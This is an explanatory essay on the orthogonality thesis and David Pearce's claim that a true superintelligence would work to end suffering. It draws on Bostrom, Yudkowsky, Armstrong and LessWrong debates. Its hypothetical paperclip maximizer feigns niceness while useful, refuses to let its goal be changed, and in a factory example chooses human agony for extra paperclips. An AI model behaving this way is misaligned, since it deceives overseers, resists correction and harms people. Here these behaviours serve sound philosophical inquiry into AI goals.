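# David Pearce on the orthogonality thesis and whether superintelligence would value ending suffering

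## The orthogonality thesis and what Pearce denies

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) might care only about paperclips. The British philosopher David Pearce replies that a mind which really knew what agony is like could not stay indifferent to it, and that a mind without this knowledge would not be fully superintelligent.

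The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He claims that on a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike money, which people usually want for what it buys. By intelligence Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are worthwhile.

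Bostrom thinks our intuitions mislead us here because we have only encountered a narrow range of minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

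The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions, which Bostrom treats as marginal. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to a system's decisions to count as that system's goal. And a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would form certain beliefs about what is good, and these beliefs would move it to act. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could believe every truth about goodness and still act as it did before.

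Hume's view of motivation supports Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be built so differently from humans that nothing inside it works like a belief or a desire.

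Bostrom also concedes that intelligence, as he defines it, may not include full rationality or moral understanding, and much of his dispute with Pearce depends on this concession. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains due on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be a superb planner, and the thesis requires only superb planning. He treats morality the same way. There may be objective moral facts, and perhaps anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, but a machine could still plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. Pearce believes that there are such facts, and he counts that faculty as part of intelligence. The two philosophers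 are therefore partly using the word "intelligence" for different things, though Pearce also thinks that a machine without the faculty would be worse at something.

### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example of a mind with an alien goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom mentions it alongside machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi forever. The paperclip example is useful because hardly anyone suspects that paperclips are valuable enough to justify such a goal.

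Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated the matter with Pearce on the forum LessWrong, explains how such a mind would work in his reference article for AI researchers, *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose, he writes, that a credible alien offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out what to do. We would estimate how many paperclips each course of action would produce, and look for the one with the highest expected number. Which one that is is a question of fact, and it is no harder to answer for someone who wants the paperclips than for someone who wants the money. So it should be possible to have an agent that does the same search without being paid.

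Such an agent would be intelligent. It would do physics whenever that led to more paperclips, and it would pretend to be nice for as long as that helped. Reflection would not change its goal. Yudkowsky compares it with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and does not want them. A paperclip maximizer that considered rewriting itself to care about living things would foresee fewer paperclips, so it would leave itself unchanged. Yudkowsky adds that if it took a person apart for the atoms, it would do so without considering whether the person's life had any worth.

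### Possible, no harder, likely

Three claims about the paperclip maximizer need different evidence, though people often conflate them. The first is that such a mind is possible, the second is that it is no harder to build than any other, and the third is that someone is likely to build it.

Yudkowsky calls the claim of possibility the weak form of the thesis. Making paperclips is a tractable goal, so at least one possible agent design pursues it. The claim does not imply that every design can have every goal, and it does not cover goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physical machines.

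According to the strong form of the thesis, having paperclips as a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of making them, and the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. Yudkowsky says this would be false if a mind could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need that defect and might outperform such a mind, so the goal itself would make an agent less capable.

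The strong form concerns how the agent works and leaves open how hard it would be for people to build. Armstrong argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Bostrom is more guarded. He notes that even if the thesis is true, someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might still find it hard to give it a goal of their choosing. He also says that simple goals like making paperclips would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values, but this is a separate claim that does not follow from orthogonality.

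Neither form of the thesis implies how likely a paperclip maximizer is. That depends on what people try to build and what their methods actually produce. The word "orthogonal" can be misleading because it suggests to many readers that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, which no argument from mere possibility could show. The thesis does imply that if a company tries to build a benevolent AI and fails, it cannot count on the AI to become benevolent just because it is intelligent.

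Pearce disputes the claim of possibility, but only for some minds. His main essay on the subject, *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), allows that a machine with no experiences, which is what he takes every digital computer to be, might turn the world's matter into anything its programmers specified. It might produce "utilitronium", matter arranged for the most intense happiness, or "dolorium", its opposite, without understanding the difference. Since one example is enough to make the weak form true, this comes close to granting the thesis as Bostrom meant it. But Pearce denies that such a machine would be a superintelligence in the full sense, and that a superintelligence in the full sense could have paperclips as its goal.

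If Pearce is right, his argument also counts against the strong form of the thesis. A mind would then keep pursuing paperclips only if it stayed ignorant of what suffering and happiness are like, and Pearce thinks this ignorance would keep it from studying conscious experience, a large part of science. This is the kind of lost ability that Yudkowsky says a critic of orthogonality would have to find. The argument doesn't address how likely a mindless optimizer is. Pearce himself calls it "at least a notional risk", and his argument doesn't rule out a careless programmer building one.

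### Pearce's project

Pearce is best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 manifesto in which he argues that biotechnology can abolish suffering in all sentient life, and that we ought to use it to do so. In 1998 he and Bostrom, who later took opposite sides on the orthogonality thesis, founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to overcome human biological limits.

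*The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an anniversary interview with William Joy, reviews Pearce's plan to end suffering. Pain signals to an animal that something is wrong. Pearce proposes using dips in well-being as the signal instead, so that a creature would still feel worse when it was in danger but would never feel bad. He calls this life based on "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss. As evidence that it could work, he points to rare people such as Jo Cameron, whose genes give her an unusually high baseline mood. Parents could choose similar genes for their children. For wild animals, he suggests gene drives, engineered stretches of DNA that spread through a population even when they would ordinarily be a handicap. He expects the project to take at least several centuries.

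Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he thinks preventing suffering is all that matters ethically. But he does not want the project to depend on that doctrine, and in the interview he worries that talking about it puts people off.

His interest in superintelligence grows out of this work. He expects it to come mainly from our descendants, as they edit their genes and join their brains to computers. He calls this full-spectrum superintelligence and defines it as "a seamless mastery of the formal and subjective properties of mind" (Pearce, 2020, *Humans and Intelligent Machines*). His shorthand is "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who made psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself.

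### The argument in five steps

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels. The pain-pleasure axis is the scale from agony to bliss, and an experience's hedonic tone is its place on that scale. Moral realism is, roughly, the view that there are moral facts which do not depend on anyone's opinion. The online essay *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* defines the naturalistic version as the view that moral value is an objective feature of the natural world. Pearce is a hedonic moral realist. He holds that the badness of suffering and the goodness of happiness are facts, and that we find them in the experiences themselves.

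The numbering that follows is a reconstruction from several of Pearce's texts, chiefly *The Biointelligence Explosion* and the interview with Joy.

1. The badness of agony is part of the experience. Someone whose hand is in a fire does not first have to prove that it would be good to take it out. The "ought", as Pearce sees it, comes with the pain, and he doubts that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense. He calls the pain-pleasure axis the world's "inbuilt metric" of value. In the interview he says that this runs counter to the orthogonality thesis. A maximizer and a minimizer of paperclips are equally conceivable, because paperclips have no value of their own for either to get wrong. Agony does, he thinks, and so no animal could evolve for which the axis ran the other way round.

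2. No subject is special, so what is bad in me is bad in anyone. Each of us has the impression that the world centres on us. Pearce calls this the egocentric illusion, and explains it as a trick of natural selection, which favoured animals that behaved as if it were true. Science has no use for a privileged point of view. Pearce and Joy discuss the consequence: agony is bad for anyone, anywhere, whatever their age, race or species. Pearce is careful about what does not follow. That all of us seek our own happiness does not mean that any of us seeks everyone's, and he remarks that "Genghis Khan wasn't trying to spread universal bliss". To get from the one to the other he relies on knowledge.

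3. A true superintelligence would know what such experiences are like. That somebody is in pain is, for Pearce, as much a fact about the natural world as the mass of the electron, and a mind that cannot grasp it is missing part of the science. He compares the position of someone blind from birth, who may reason flawlessly and still not know what it is to see. So his list of what full-spectrum superintelligence requires goes well beyond the abilities that IQ tests score. It includes the capacity to take up other points of view, to explore many kinds of consciousness, and to tell what matters from what does not. Faster computers clearly help with the IQ-test abilities. About the rest he is doubtful.

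4. To know another's agony fully is to be moved against it as if it were one's own. Pearce admits the obvious difficulty, that sociopaths know their victims suffer and do not care. His answer is that knowledge of this kind comes in degrees, and that theirs is shallow. The model he has in mind is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which a person who sees someone else cut themselves feels a stab of pain too. Nobody who felt the pain of others in this way, he argues, could go about hurting them wantonly. This is how he gets past Hume. If fully knowing a pain involves feeling it, and the feeling brings its own urge to make it stop, then the knowledge does not need a separate desire to set it to work. Yudkowsky gives the name "universalist moral internalism" to the general view that knowing what is right must motivate every mind that knows it, and says that orthogonality flatly contradicts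 it. Pearce needs it only for pain and pleasure.

5. So such a mind would not pursue paperclips at the cost of suffering, and would work to end suffering. It would take in every point of view at once and treat each pain within its reach as the rest of us treat a hand in the fire. The second half of this asks for more than the first, since a mind might refuse to cause suffering and still do nothing about the suffering already there. Pearce wants both, but he puts the larger claim cautiously: "perhaps" a full-spectrum superintelligence would pull back the hand on behalf of all the sentient life it could reach, and what that would mean in practice he calls unclear.

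## Whether the badness of pain is a fact that binds every mind

In his first two steps, Pearce argues from how his own agony feels to a claim about everyone's agony. He defended both steps at length in 2013, in the comments on a LessWrong guide to decision theory, where Yudkowsky and several others replied to him.

### Moore's open question

Pearce told Yudkowsky that it is "not an open question" whether one's own unbearable agony is subjectively bad. The phrase comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that nobody can define goodness as a natural property such as pleasure. Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that "good" and "pleasant" do not mean the same thing. Whether a bachelor is unmarried, for example, is a closed question to anyone who knows what "bachelor" means. Pearce thinks the badness of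 agony is also a closed question, at least for the person in it. He wrote that experiences on the pain-pleasure axis have "a normative aspect built into their very nature", though he added that nobody understands why.

Much depends on what "subjectively" means. Hardly anyone denies that agony is bad for the person in it, if that means it feels awful. But Moore was asking whether anyone has a reason to end it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, suspects that people who argue like Pearce slide from how an experience feels to what anyone ought to do about it. He imagines a hedonist questioning a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, and even that he could not be wrong about how it feels. But when the hedonist concludes that pleasure is therefore good, the nihilist objects that he was only describing a feeling.

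This objection works best against philosophers who place goodness outside the natural world. Pearce places it inside, so he can reply that the badness of agony is just its awfulness. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a view like this in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). As Carlsmith reconstructs it, we get the concept of goodness from feeling pleasure, much as we get the concept of red from seeing red, and "good" just means that way of feeling. We then wrongly apply the word to things outside the mind. Rawlette accepts that her view makes it incoherent to say that a pleasure isn't good in any respect, which is close to what Pearce says about agony that doesn't matter. Neil Sinhababu defends a related position in papers such as *Pleasure is Goodness; Morality is Universal*.

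Carlsmith replies that the argument now depends entirely on the definition, and that introspection cannot tell us whether the definition is right. In his example, Phoebe has refused in writing ever to enter a machine that would give her pleasant but false experiences. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in one anyway, because she will have more pleasure there. Wendell, who sees this happen, feels sure that Allan has wronged her, and he also feels sure that the pleasure of his own hot bath is good. A hedonist who wants him to give up the first belief and keep the second must convince him that "good" means "pleasant", and he cannot learn that by introspecting on the pleasure of his bath.

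Rawlette may still be right about what "good" means, since she has other arguments. But Pearce can no longer claim that feeling pain is enough to know that it is bad in the sense that matters. The definition also does little to refute the orthogonality thesis, because if "bad" just means "feels awful", a paperclip maximizer can agree that agony is bad and carry on making paperclips.

### The paperclip fetishist

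Pearce also supports step 1 by contrasting agony with a value that he thinks plainly derives from something else. He imagines scientists who set out to make a man love paperclips more than anything else. They might imprint him when young, as Konrad Lorenz did with his goslings, put electrodes in the reward and punishment centres of his brain, indoctrinate him, and promise him paradise. The man would end up a paperclip fetishist, and the supreme value of paperclips would look to him like a fact about paperclips.

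To turn the world into paperclips, though, he will have to learn a great deal of science, including some about his own brain. He will find out that the thought of a paperclip excites him only because older parts of his brain, which produce pleasure and pain, send signals to the regions where he thinks. If surgeons cut those connections, or if he takes drugs that block dopamine and the brain's opioid receptors, paperclips will no longer excite him. Pearce thinks he would then realise that the paperclips themselves never had value. Someone in agony cannot make a similar discovery about agony, because its badness does not depend on anything outside it.

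Sarokrae, another commenter, objected that this man is not a paperclip maximizer, because he really wants the reward, and his love of paperclips would fade if someone moved the electrodes. A paperclip maximizer has no such deeper want. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the machine he has in mind never has to enjoy anything. Pearce asked how a representation of a paperclip could be rewarding to a mind with no hedonic tone, and admitted he was struggling with the idea. A commenter called wedrifid answered that "rewarding" is only a loose human word for the way the machine ranks possible futures.

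The fetishist is therefore evidence about minds like ours, and even among those minds Pearce has to explain exceptions. A commenter called CCC mentioned people who seek out pain, and said that the needle at a blood donation clinic hurts without being at all disturbing. Pearce replied that nobody relishes being waterboarded. He said masochists enjoy pain because their rituals release the brain's own opioids, and that they would stop enjoying it if a drug blocked these opioids.

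This answer is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about unpleasantness, whatever causes it, being bad for everyone. Another commenter suggested that if a creature loved one thing and hated another, we would call them its pleasure and its pain. On that usage Pearce's claim is true by definition, and a paperclip maximizer would be "in pain" whenever it ran short of paperclips. Pearce needs unpleasantness to be a particular feeling that we can recognise apart from what a creature avoids. He also concedes, in a reply collected in *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025) on his website, HedWeb, that he has no adequate explanation for the very few Buddhist monks who seem completely indifferent to pain, even while burning themselves to death.

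### Why happiness seems compelling

Yudkowsky tries to explain why step 1 is so tempting. Something in a brain has to make it pursue happiness, and we can think of this as an instruction. When we look inward, we don't see the instruction, only that happiness seems desirable, so we take desirability to be a property of happiness. In Yudkowsky's words, this is "your mind reifying the internal data describing its motivation to do something", where to reify is to mistake something abstract for a thing in the world. The same mistake affects how we picture other minds. When we imagine an alien that fully understands happiness, we use our own brains, which contain the instruction, so we imagine that the alien wants happiness too.

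He once held Pearce's view. He read Pearce's website at sixteen and grew up accepting what he calls a dutiful obligation to be extremely happy all the time. He dates his change of mind to 2003, when he arrived at this explanation. He still believes that a happy universe is better than a universe of paperclips, and that this is a truth rather than a matter of taste, but he no longer believes it would move every mind. He also found that he didn't much want to be extremely happy all the time.

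If Yudkowsky is right, happiness would seem desirable in itself whether or not it was, so its seeming desirable is no evidence that it is. This is a serious problem for Pearce, who rests most of step 1 on how such experiences seem. But Yudkowsky has given only a sketch. Although he claims to "fully and exactly understand" the confusion, nobody has shown how an instruction in a brain comes to feel like anything, and Pearce does not accept that feelings reduce to instructions. The sketch is also better at explaining why we think happiness is worth pursuing than why agony hurts.

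### Wanting and liking

Pearce replied by asking whether a mind without motivation would be unable to feel bliss. He had heard that heroin produces bliss without desire. He said this state could also be produced deliberately by knocking out the dopamine system and stimulating the opioid receptors in two small "hedonic hotspots", one in the ventral pallidum and the other in the nucleus accumbens. Boosting dopamine while disabling the opioid pathways would instead produce desire without pleasure.

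Neuroscientists call these two things wanting and liking, and the distinction owes much to Kent Berridge's work. In one experiment, he and his colleagues removed almost all the dopamine from the reward regions of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But when sugar touched their tongues, they still made the faces rats make when they like a taste.

Yudkowsky said he was near the limit of what he could be confident about, but he offered two answers. The first was that a heroin user may want nothing during the high but will remember it later and want more. He doubted that an experience could be a reward if it left no preference for having it again. The second was about an imagined "superBuddhist" who can no longer desire or choose anything. He suggested that such a person would also be incapable of happiness, and that we think otherwise only because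 we imagine the state with minds that still want things. The rats are some evidence against this, though a rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what it feels.

This evidence is a problem for both Pearce and Yudkowsky. If bliss can exist without desire, pleasure is not just how our own motivation feels from the inside, and Yudkowsky's explanation needs revising. But pleasure then doesn't have to motivate anyone either, so a superintelligence could know exactly what bliss is like and do nothing to spread it.

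Pearce could limit his argument to pain, which matters more to his ethics. A person in perfect bliss may want nothing more, but wanting agony to stop seems to be part of what agony is. Even this is disputed. The philosopher David Lewis described "mad pain", which feels exactly like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects on what a person wants or does. Some philosophers think such a state would not be pain at all, and agreeing with them would help Pearce's argument.

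The distinction also weakens the story of the paperclip fetishist. Pearce has him take one drug that blocks dopamine and another that blocks opioids. Blocking dopamine would sap his desire for paperclips wherever their value came from, so his loss of interest doesn't show that their value came from pleasure. Blocking only the opioids would be a better test. By Pearce's own account of the brain, the man might then stop enjoying paperclips but still want them.

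### Jane and the cow

Suppose step 1 is right, and agony is bad for whoever is in it. Step 2 is meant to make that agony everyone's concern. The decision theory guide on LessWrong had an example in which a woman called Jane chooses between hamburger and monkfish at a new restaurant. Pearce added the cow's preference to the example. He argued that Jane would enjoy a hamburger only slightly more than a veggieburger, while having her throat slit is a ghastly experience for the cow. The cow's preference is therefore much stronger than Jane's, and Pearce held that an ideally rational agent would act on the stronger preference. In his view, Jane fails to do so because only her own preference is vivid to her.

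Pearce thinks this egocentric illusion distorts far more than decisions about lunch, and that it could lead a parent to sacrifice a small faraway country to save one child. In his view, preferences count according to their strength, so a human or a pig always outweighs a mosquito.

Pearce wants Jane to correct the illusion by adopting what the philosopher Thomas Nagel calls the "view from nowhere". We approach this view when we describe the world, ourselves included, without relying on our own position in it. Scientists aim for such a view, and nothing in it marks Jane's experiences as more real than the cow's. Pearce says building a bias towards humans into decision theory is no more rational than putting the Earth at the centre of physics.

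The commenter nshepperd pointed out, however, that maximizing utility is not utilitarianism. Decision theory is about how an agent can satisfy its own preferences, and nothing in the mathematics requires the agent to average in anyone else's. Pearce had compared eating the burger to drinking despite the hangover that will follow. Jane knows she will strongly prefer not to have a hangover tomorrow, but her friends are here now, so she keeps drinking. We would call this irrational, and he thinks she makes the same mistake when she eats the burger. Another commenter, GloriaSidorum, replied that Jane will suffer the hangover but not the slit throat, so if her goal is her own pleasure, she should skip the drink and eat the burger.

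Pearce's reply is his best argument for step 2. Jane cares about tomorrow's hangover because she will be the one who has it. But Pearce, following Parfit, doubts that any deep fact makes her and the woman who wakes up tomorrow the same person. Jane gives a lot of weight to her "namesake" tomorrow, less to her namesake in thirty years, and almost none to the cow, and he thinks the same bias explains all three. She could avoid the charge of inconsistency by counting only what she wants now, but Pearce thinks that is far too poor a basis for a theory of rational choice.

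The argument gives a reason to doubt ordinary selfishness, but it doesn't show what should replace it. Carlsmith notes that a hedonist could become an egoist about moments, aiming at each moment only for the pleasure of that moment. Doubts about personal identity do less damage to this view than to ordinary egoism. It may be a bleak way to live, but Pearce has not shown that it involves a mistake about the world. The argument also has little force against a paperclip maximizer, which isn't selfish in the first place. It has no special concern for its own future experiences, if it has any, and its goal doesn't depend on who owns the paperclips.

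In the 2025 reply on HedWeb, Pearce combined steps 1 and 2 in one sentence: "If suffering is bad for me, then it's bad for any sentient being anywhere." If he means that each being's suffering is bad for that being, this follows, but Jane can accept it and keep eating her burger. He needs the stronger claim that each being's suffering gives every other being a reason to stop it, which does not follow from the fact that nobody is special. A city map can be accurate without marking the reader's location, and a woman who uses it to find her own house makes no mistake about geography. Jane could likewise have a perfect record of everyone's preferences and use it to satisfy her own.

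### What kind of realist Pearce is

In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Pearce said that his case about Jane does not require moral realism. He argued that she is irrational if she arbitrarily favours a weak preference over a strong one, whether or not there are moral facts. Yudkowsky thought moral realism was the "giant elephant in this room".

The word "realist" caused trouble because, on some definitions, Yudkowsky is one too. He calls himself a moral cognitivist: he thinks that moral statements are true or false, and that some are true. When he says that happiness is better than paperclips, he means that it ranks higher by the standard that people like him refer to when they say "better". A paperclip maximizer could work out what that standard implies and have no interest in it. Yudkowsky uses "realism" to mean the belief that some facts would motivate any possible mind that knew them. He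 rejects that belief and attributes it to Pearce. A commenter named Rob proposed a milder reading, on which Pearce thinks that one moral standard is objectively right and that a person who ignores the interests of cows is irrational by any standard. Rob added that Pearce then had to justify that moral standard without assuming another.

Yudkowsky seems right that Pearce needs some form of realism. Pearce's claim about Jane depends on the word "arbitrarily". From her point of view, favouring her own preference isn't arbitrary, since it is the one she has. It is arbitrary only if rationality requires every agent, whatever it cares about, to ignore whose preference it is. To say that rationality requires this is to make a realist claim about reasons, even if Pearce doesn't call it moral.

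Some moral realists argue against the orthogonality thesis without giving pain any special role. They say a superintelligence would reason well enough to discover mathematical truths that no experiment could reveal, so it should also discover moral truths and, being rational, act on them. They often cite Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, because they think a fully rational person would lose this indifference. But Parfit's man makes no factual mistake. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt as much as any other, and that he will be the one to feel it. If he is still irrational, then he has all the relevant knowledge and wants the wrong thing, which defenders of orthogonality say can happen. Better reasoning also may not lead every mind to the same moral views, since a false moral view can be perfectly coherent, and a mind that started from one might only make it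 more consistent.

Pearce's version is narrower, but he at least tries to explain how a moral fact could influence a mind. Yudkowsky had told him that at some stage a fact must take control of a mind, whatever its design, and change what it does. Pearce proposes pain itself, which he thinks a mind cannot fully know about without feeling it.

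## Whether a mind can understand suffering and not care

In his third and fourth steps, Pearce claims that a true superintelligence would know what agony is like, and that any mind that fully knew this would be moved to stop it, whoever was suffering. If he is right, a machine that tortured people to make paperclips would not fully know what agony is like, however good it was at making paperclips.

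### Taking every point of view

Pearce concedes that benevolence and intelligence seem separate, and that the idea of a malevolent God doesn't seem incoherent. But he thinks we should judge a mind by how adequately it represents the world, and that a mind can represent some parts well and others badly. It might understand perfectly how someone reasons and have almost no grasp of how that person's pain feels.

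Pearce argues that humans became the cognitively dominant species partly because we are so good at imagining how things look to others, though we do it patchily and with a bias towards ourselves. A full-spectrum superintelligence would do it without bias, and would understand your point of view better than you do. He concludes that it "does care in virtue of its full-spectrum representational capacities".

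In 2019 the blog Qualia Computing republished the passage as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*. A reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that it assumes a superintelligence would model other minds as humans do. We imagine someone else's pain with the same machinery that produces our own. A machine could use separate machinery for each, and Worley saw no reason to expect empathy from one that did. A commenter called algekalipso defended Pearce's conclusion by limiting it to fewer minds, replying that such a machine might well take over the world but would not count as full-spectrum because it could not explore unfamiliar kinds of experience.

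Pearce also gives a reason to doubt that knowing other minds makes us kinder. He expects brain scanners to allow a sort of telepathy before long, and predicts that most people would find it traumatic because many of our thoughts about each other are ill-natured. He thinks most relationships would collapse if we shared them. His argument therefore has to rest on sharing other people's pain, since sharing their thoughts could just as easily cause conflict.

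### The paperclipper discovers agony

Pearce put the argument to Yudkowsky in the comments on LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ*. He had assumed that Yudkowsky's paperclipper was unconscious, and was surprised to read that it could understand happiness and pain. If it came across consciousness for the first time, he argued, this would be a momentous discovery about the natural world, and a superior intelligence should be ready to revise its most basic assumptions when something surprises it. He asked how it could learn what agony is and keep the same goal, and wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

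Pearce compared the paperclipper to someone building a perpetual motion machine, who would stop if he understood the second law of thermodynamics. But the inventor would stop because he wants a working machine and has learned that he can't build one. Learning about agony wouldn't give a paperclipper any reason to think its factories will fail. The commenter wedrifid instead compared the paperclipper to a microchip engineer who could learn about cubist painting if someone paid her to, and would go on designing chips afterwards.

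### How a paperclipper chooses

Yudkowsky replied that his machine takes whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. Animals learn partly through reward and punishment, but this machine only predicts outcomes and chooses actions, so he sees no need for it to feel pleasure or pain.

Suppose it is comparing two plans for a factory, and that its model of both is perfect:

| Plan | Paperclips | Days of human agony |
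| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| B | 1,200,000 | 10,000 |

The machine picks plan B because it ranks the plans by the middle column alone. It has read the last column too, and may have needed it to get the paperclip count right, since workers in agony are slower and more likely to revolt. Plan B makes 200,000 more paperclips and causes 10,000 more days of agony, which is 20 paperclips per day of agony. A mind that would give up more than 20 paperclips to prevent a day of agony would pick plan A, even if it agreed with the machine on every figure in the table.

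Yudkowsky had told Pearce that a fact would have to take control of the machine. In the example, something about the last column would have to change the rule for ranking plans. Nothing in the rule makes this happen, however accurate the last column is.

Pearce kept returning to what the machine fails to understand. Yudkowsky replied that a paperclipper could work out exactly how happiness motivates Pearce without being happy or sympathetic itself. It could predict everything Pearce did, including how much he would want happiness in any situation, and explain why he writes papers about how hard happiness is to describe. By knowledge, Yudkowsky means the ability to narrow down which possible state of the world is the actual one, and in that sense the paperclipper would have nothing left to learn about happiness.

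He allowed that someone could define knowledge more strictly, so that knowing a feeling includes being moved by it. But a conscious paperclip maximizer might feel that paperclips are wonderful, and under this definition Pearce could not know that feeling until he too was compelled to make paperclips. He would be ignorant of it in the same sense that a machine unmoved by agony is ignorant of agony.

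### What a critic of orthogonality has to deny

Yudkowsky then said that a superintelligence should be able to predict how many paperclips an action would lead to, find plans that would lead to unusually many, and work out which possible minds would be good at these tasks. All three abilities involve only questions of fact, which a mind could answer without wanting paperclips. Once a machine has the answers, someone can connect them to whatever controls its actions, and the result is a paperclip maximizer. To rule out such a machine, a critic has to say that a superintelligence could not know these facts.

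Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument in *General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper he posted on LessWrong in 2012. An AI of human ability whose goal is to make paperclips could consult an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. The AI could propose actions, ask what each would lead to, and carry out the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together, the two would work as a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so anyone who thinks such a maximizer can't exist must also think that nobody can build an Oracle.

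Armstrong also lists what would follow if no efficient agent could have a certain goal. A being with unlimited intelligence and time could not design an efficient agent with that goal, and neither could a human society that worked on it for a million years. No training by reward or course of evolution could produce one either. He finds these claims extraordinary, and thinks we should accept orthogonality until someone names such a goal and argues for every one of them.

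One part of his case needed correcting, though the argument from Oracles doesn't depend on it. He had said that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, would work with any goal. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI can only maximize a reward signal from its own senses, and that making it pursue something in the outside world is a hard problem.

Someone who believes in moral truth might say that an Oracle would discover it and then refuse to help make paperclips at the cost of suffering. Yudkowsky expected this objection, and preferred his own version because critics would find it harder to say that a superintelligence couldn't know something. Armstrong agreed, but thought Yudkowsky still had to show that one could get the knowledge out of the machine in a usable form.

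Pearce can accept that a machine could know all these facts about plans, because none of them is about what agony is like. A commenter called whowhowho, who often took Pearce's side, tried to go further. He argued that a mind needs a very broad understanding to be really good at planning, and that a mind with such an understanding would not keep such a narrow interest. Pearce has to prove the second of these claims.

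### Three senses of "understand"

Pearce's main answer drew on step 3. He argued that however well a paperclipper predicted the behavior of people in pain, it would still not know what their pain felt like.

Another commenter separated three things that people in the discussion were calling understanding. The first is being able to predict what someone will do. The second adds knowing what their experience feels like, and the third adds sympathy, which includes caring how they feel. Yudkowsky's paperclipper can predict. Pearce wants it to know the feeling as well, and expects sympathy to follow. The commenter thought sympathy might not follow, since a mind could know everything someone felt and not care.

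ArisKatsaris, also on LessWrong, suspected that the whole dispute was about the word "understand". That is true only if Pearce includes sympathy in its meaning. A mind that understood agony would then care about it by definition, but we would have no reason to expect a superintelligence to understand it in that sense. If Pearce means only knowing what agony feels like, he is claiming that any mind with that knowledge would care, and that could be false.

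Pearce also answered Yudkowsky's point about symmetry by saying he saw no evidence of a second scale of felt value besides the one from agony to bliss. "Without hedonic tone, how can anything matter at all?" he asked. If nobody could have a feeling, distinct from ordinary pleasure, that paperclips are supremely wonderful, then Pearce isn't ignorant of anything when he doesn't want them.

One commenter offered obsessive-compulsive disorder as a human example of such a feeling. Someone with the disorder may feel that she must wash her hands again, but we don't think understanding her would make us wash ours. Pearce could say that her compulsion gets its force from anxiety, which is unpleasant and so belongs on the scale he already accepts. Another commenter asked how anyone examining an unfamiliar mind could tell whether its values were on that scale or a different one, and Pearce didn't offer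 a test.

If Pearce is right that there is only one scale, then we aren't missing a feeling that would make us love paperclips. But that answers only part of the objection. The machine Yudkowsky described doesn't need to feel anything about paperclips, so it could exist whether or not there is a second scale.

The same commenter accepted that if a paperclipper felt other people's agony, and this gave it some desire to stop that agony, it would prefer not to cause suffering, all else being equal. But it might still accept the suffering in exchange for paperclips, just as people put up with pain for things they value. In the factory example, it would have to value preventing a day of agony at more than 20 paperclips. CCC, who had raised the case of the blood donor's needle, said that if it cared about paperclips a million times more than about pleasure and pain, the pain would hardly affect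 what it did. Pearce's argument requires the desire to stop suffering to outweigh the paperclipper's other desires, and knowing what a feeling is like doesn't obviously settle how much it should count against everything else.

### Psychopaths and mirror-touch

Shminux, another LessWrong commenter, thought psychopaths were a clear counterexample, because they can understand people very well and use that understanding to exploit them. Pearce first replied that psychopaths have a serious cognitive deficit, because the egocentric illusion is especially strong in them. Shminux answered that a psychopath might call this an advantage.

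Pearce also conceded that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves. But he said a psychopath can't represent a victim's experience as if it were his own. The psychopath would need a form of mirror-touch synaesthesia that covered every kind of experience, not only touch.

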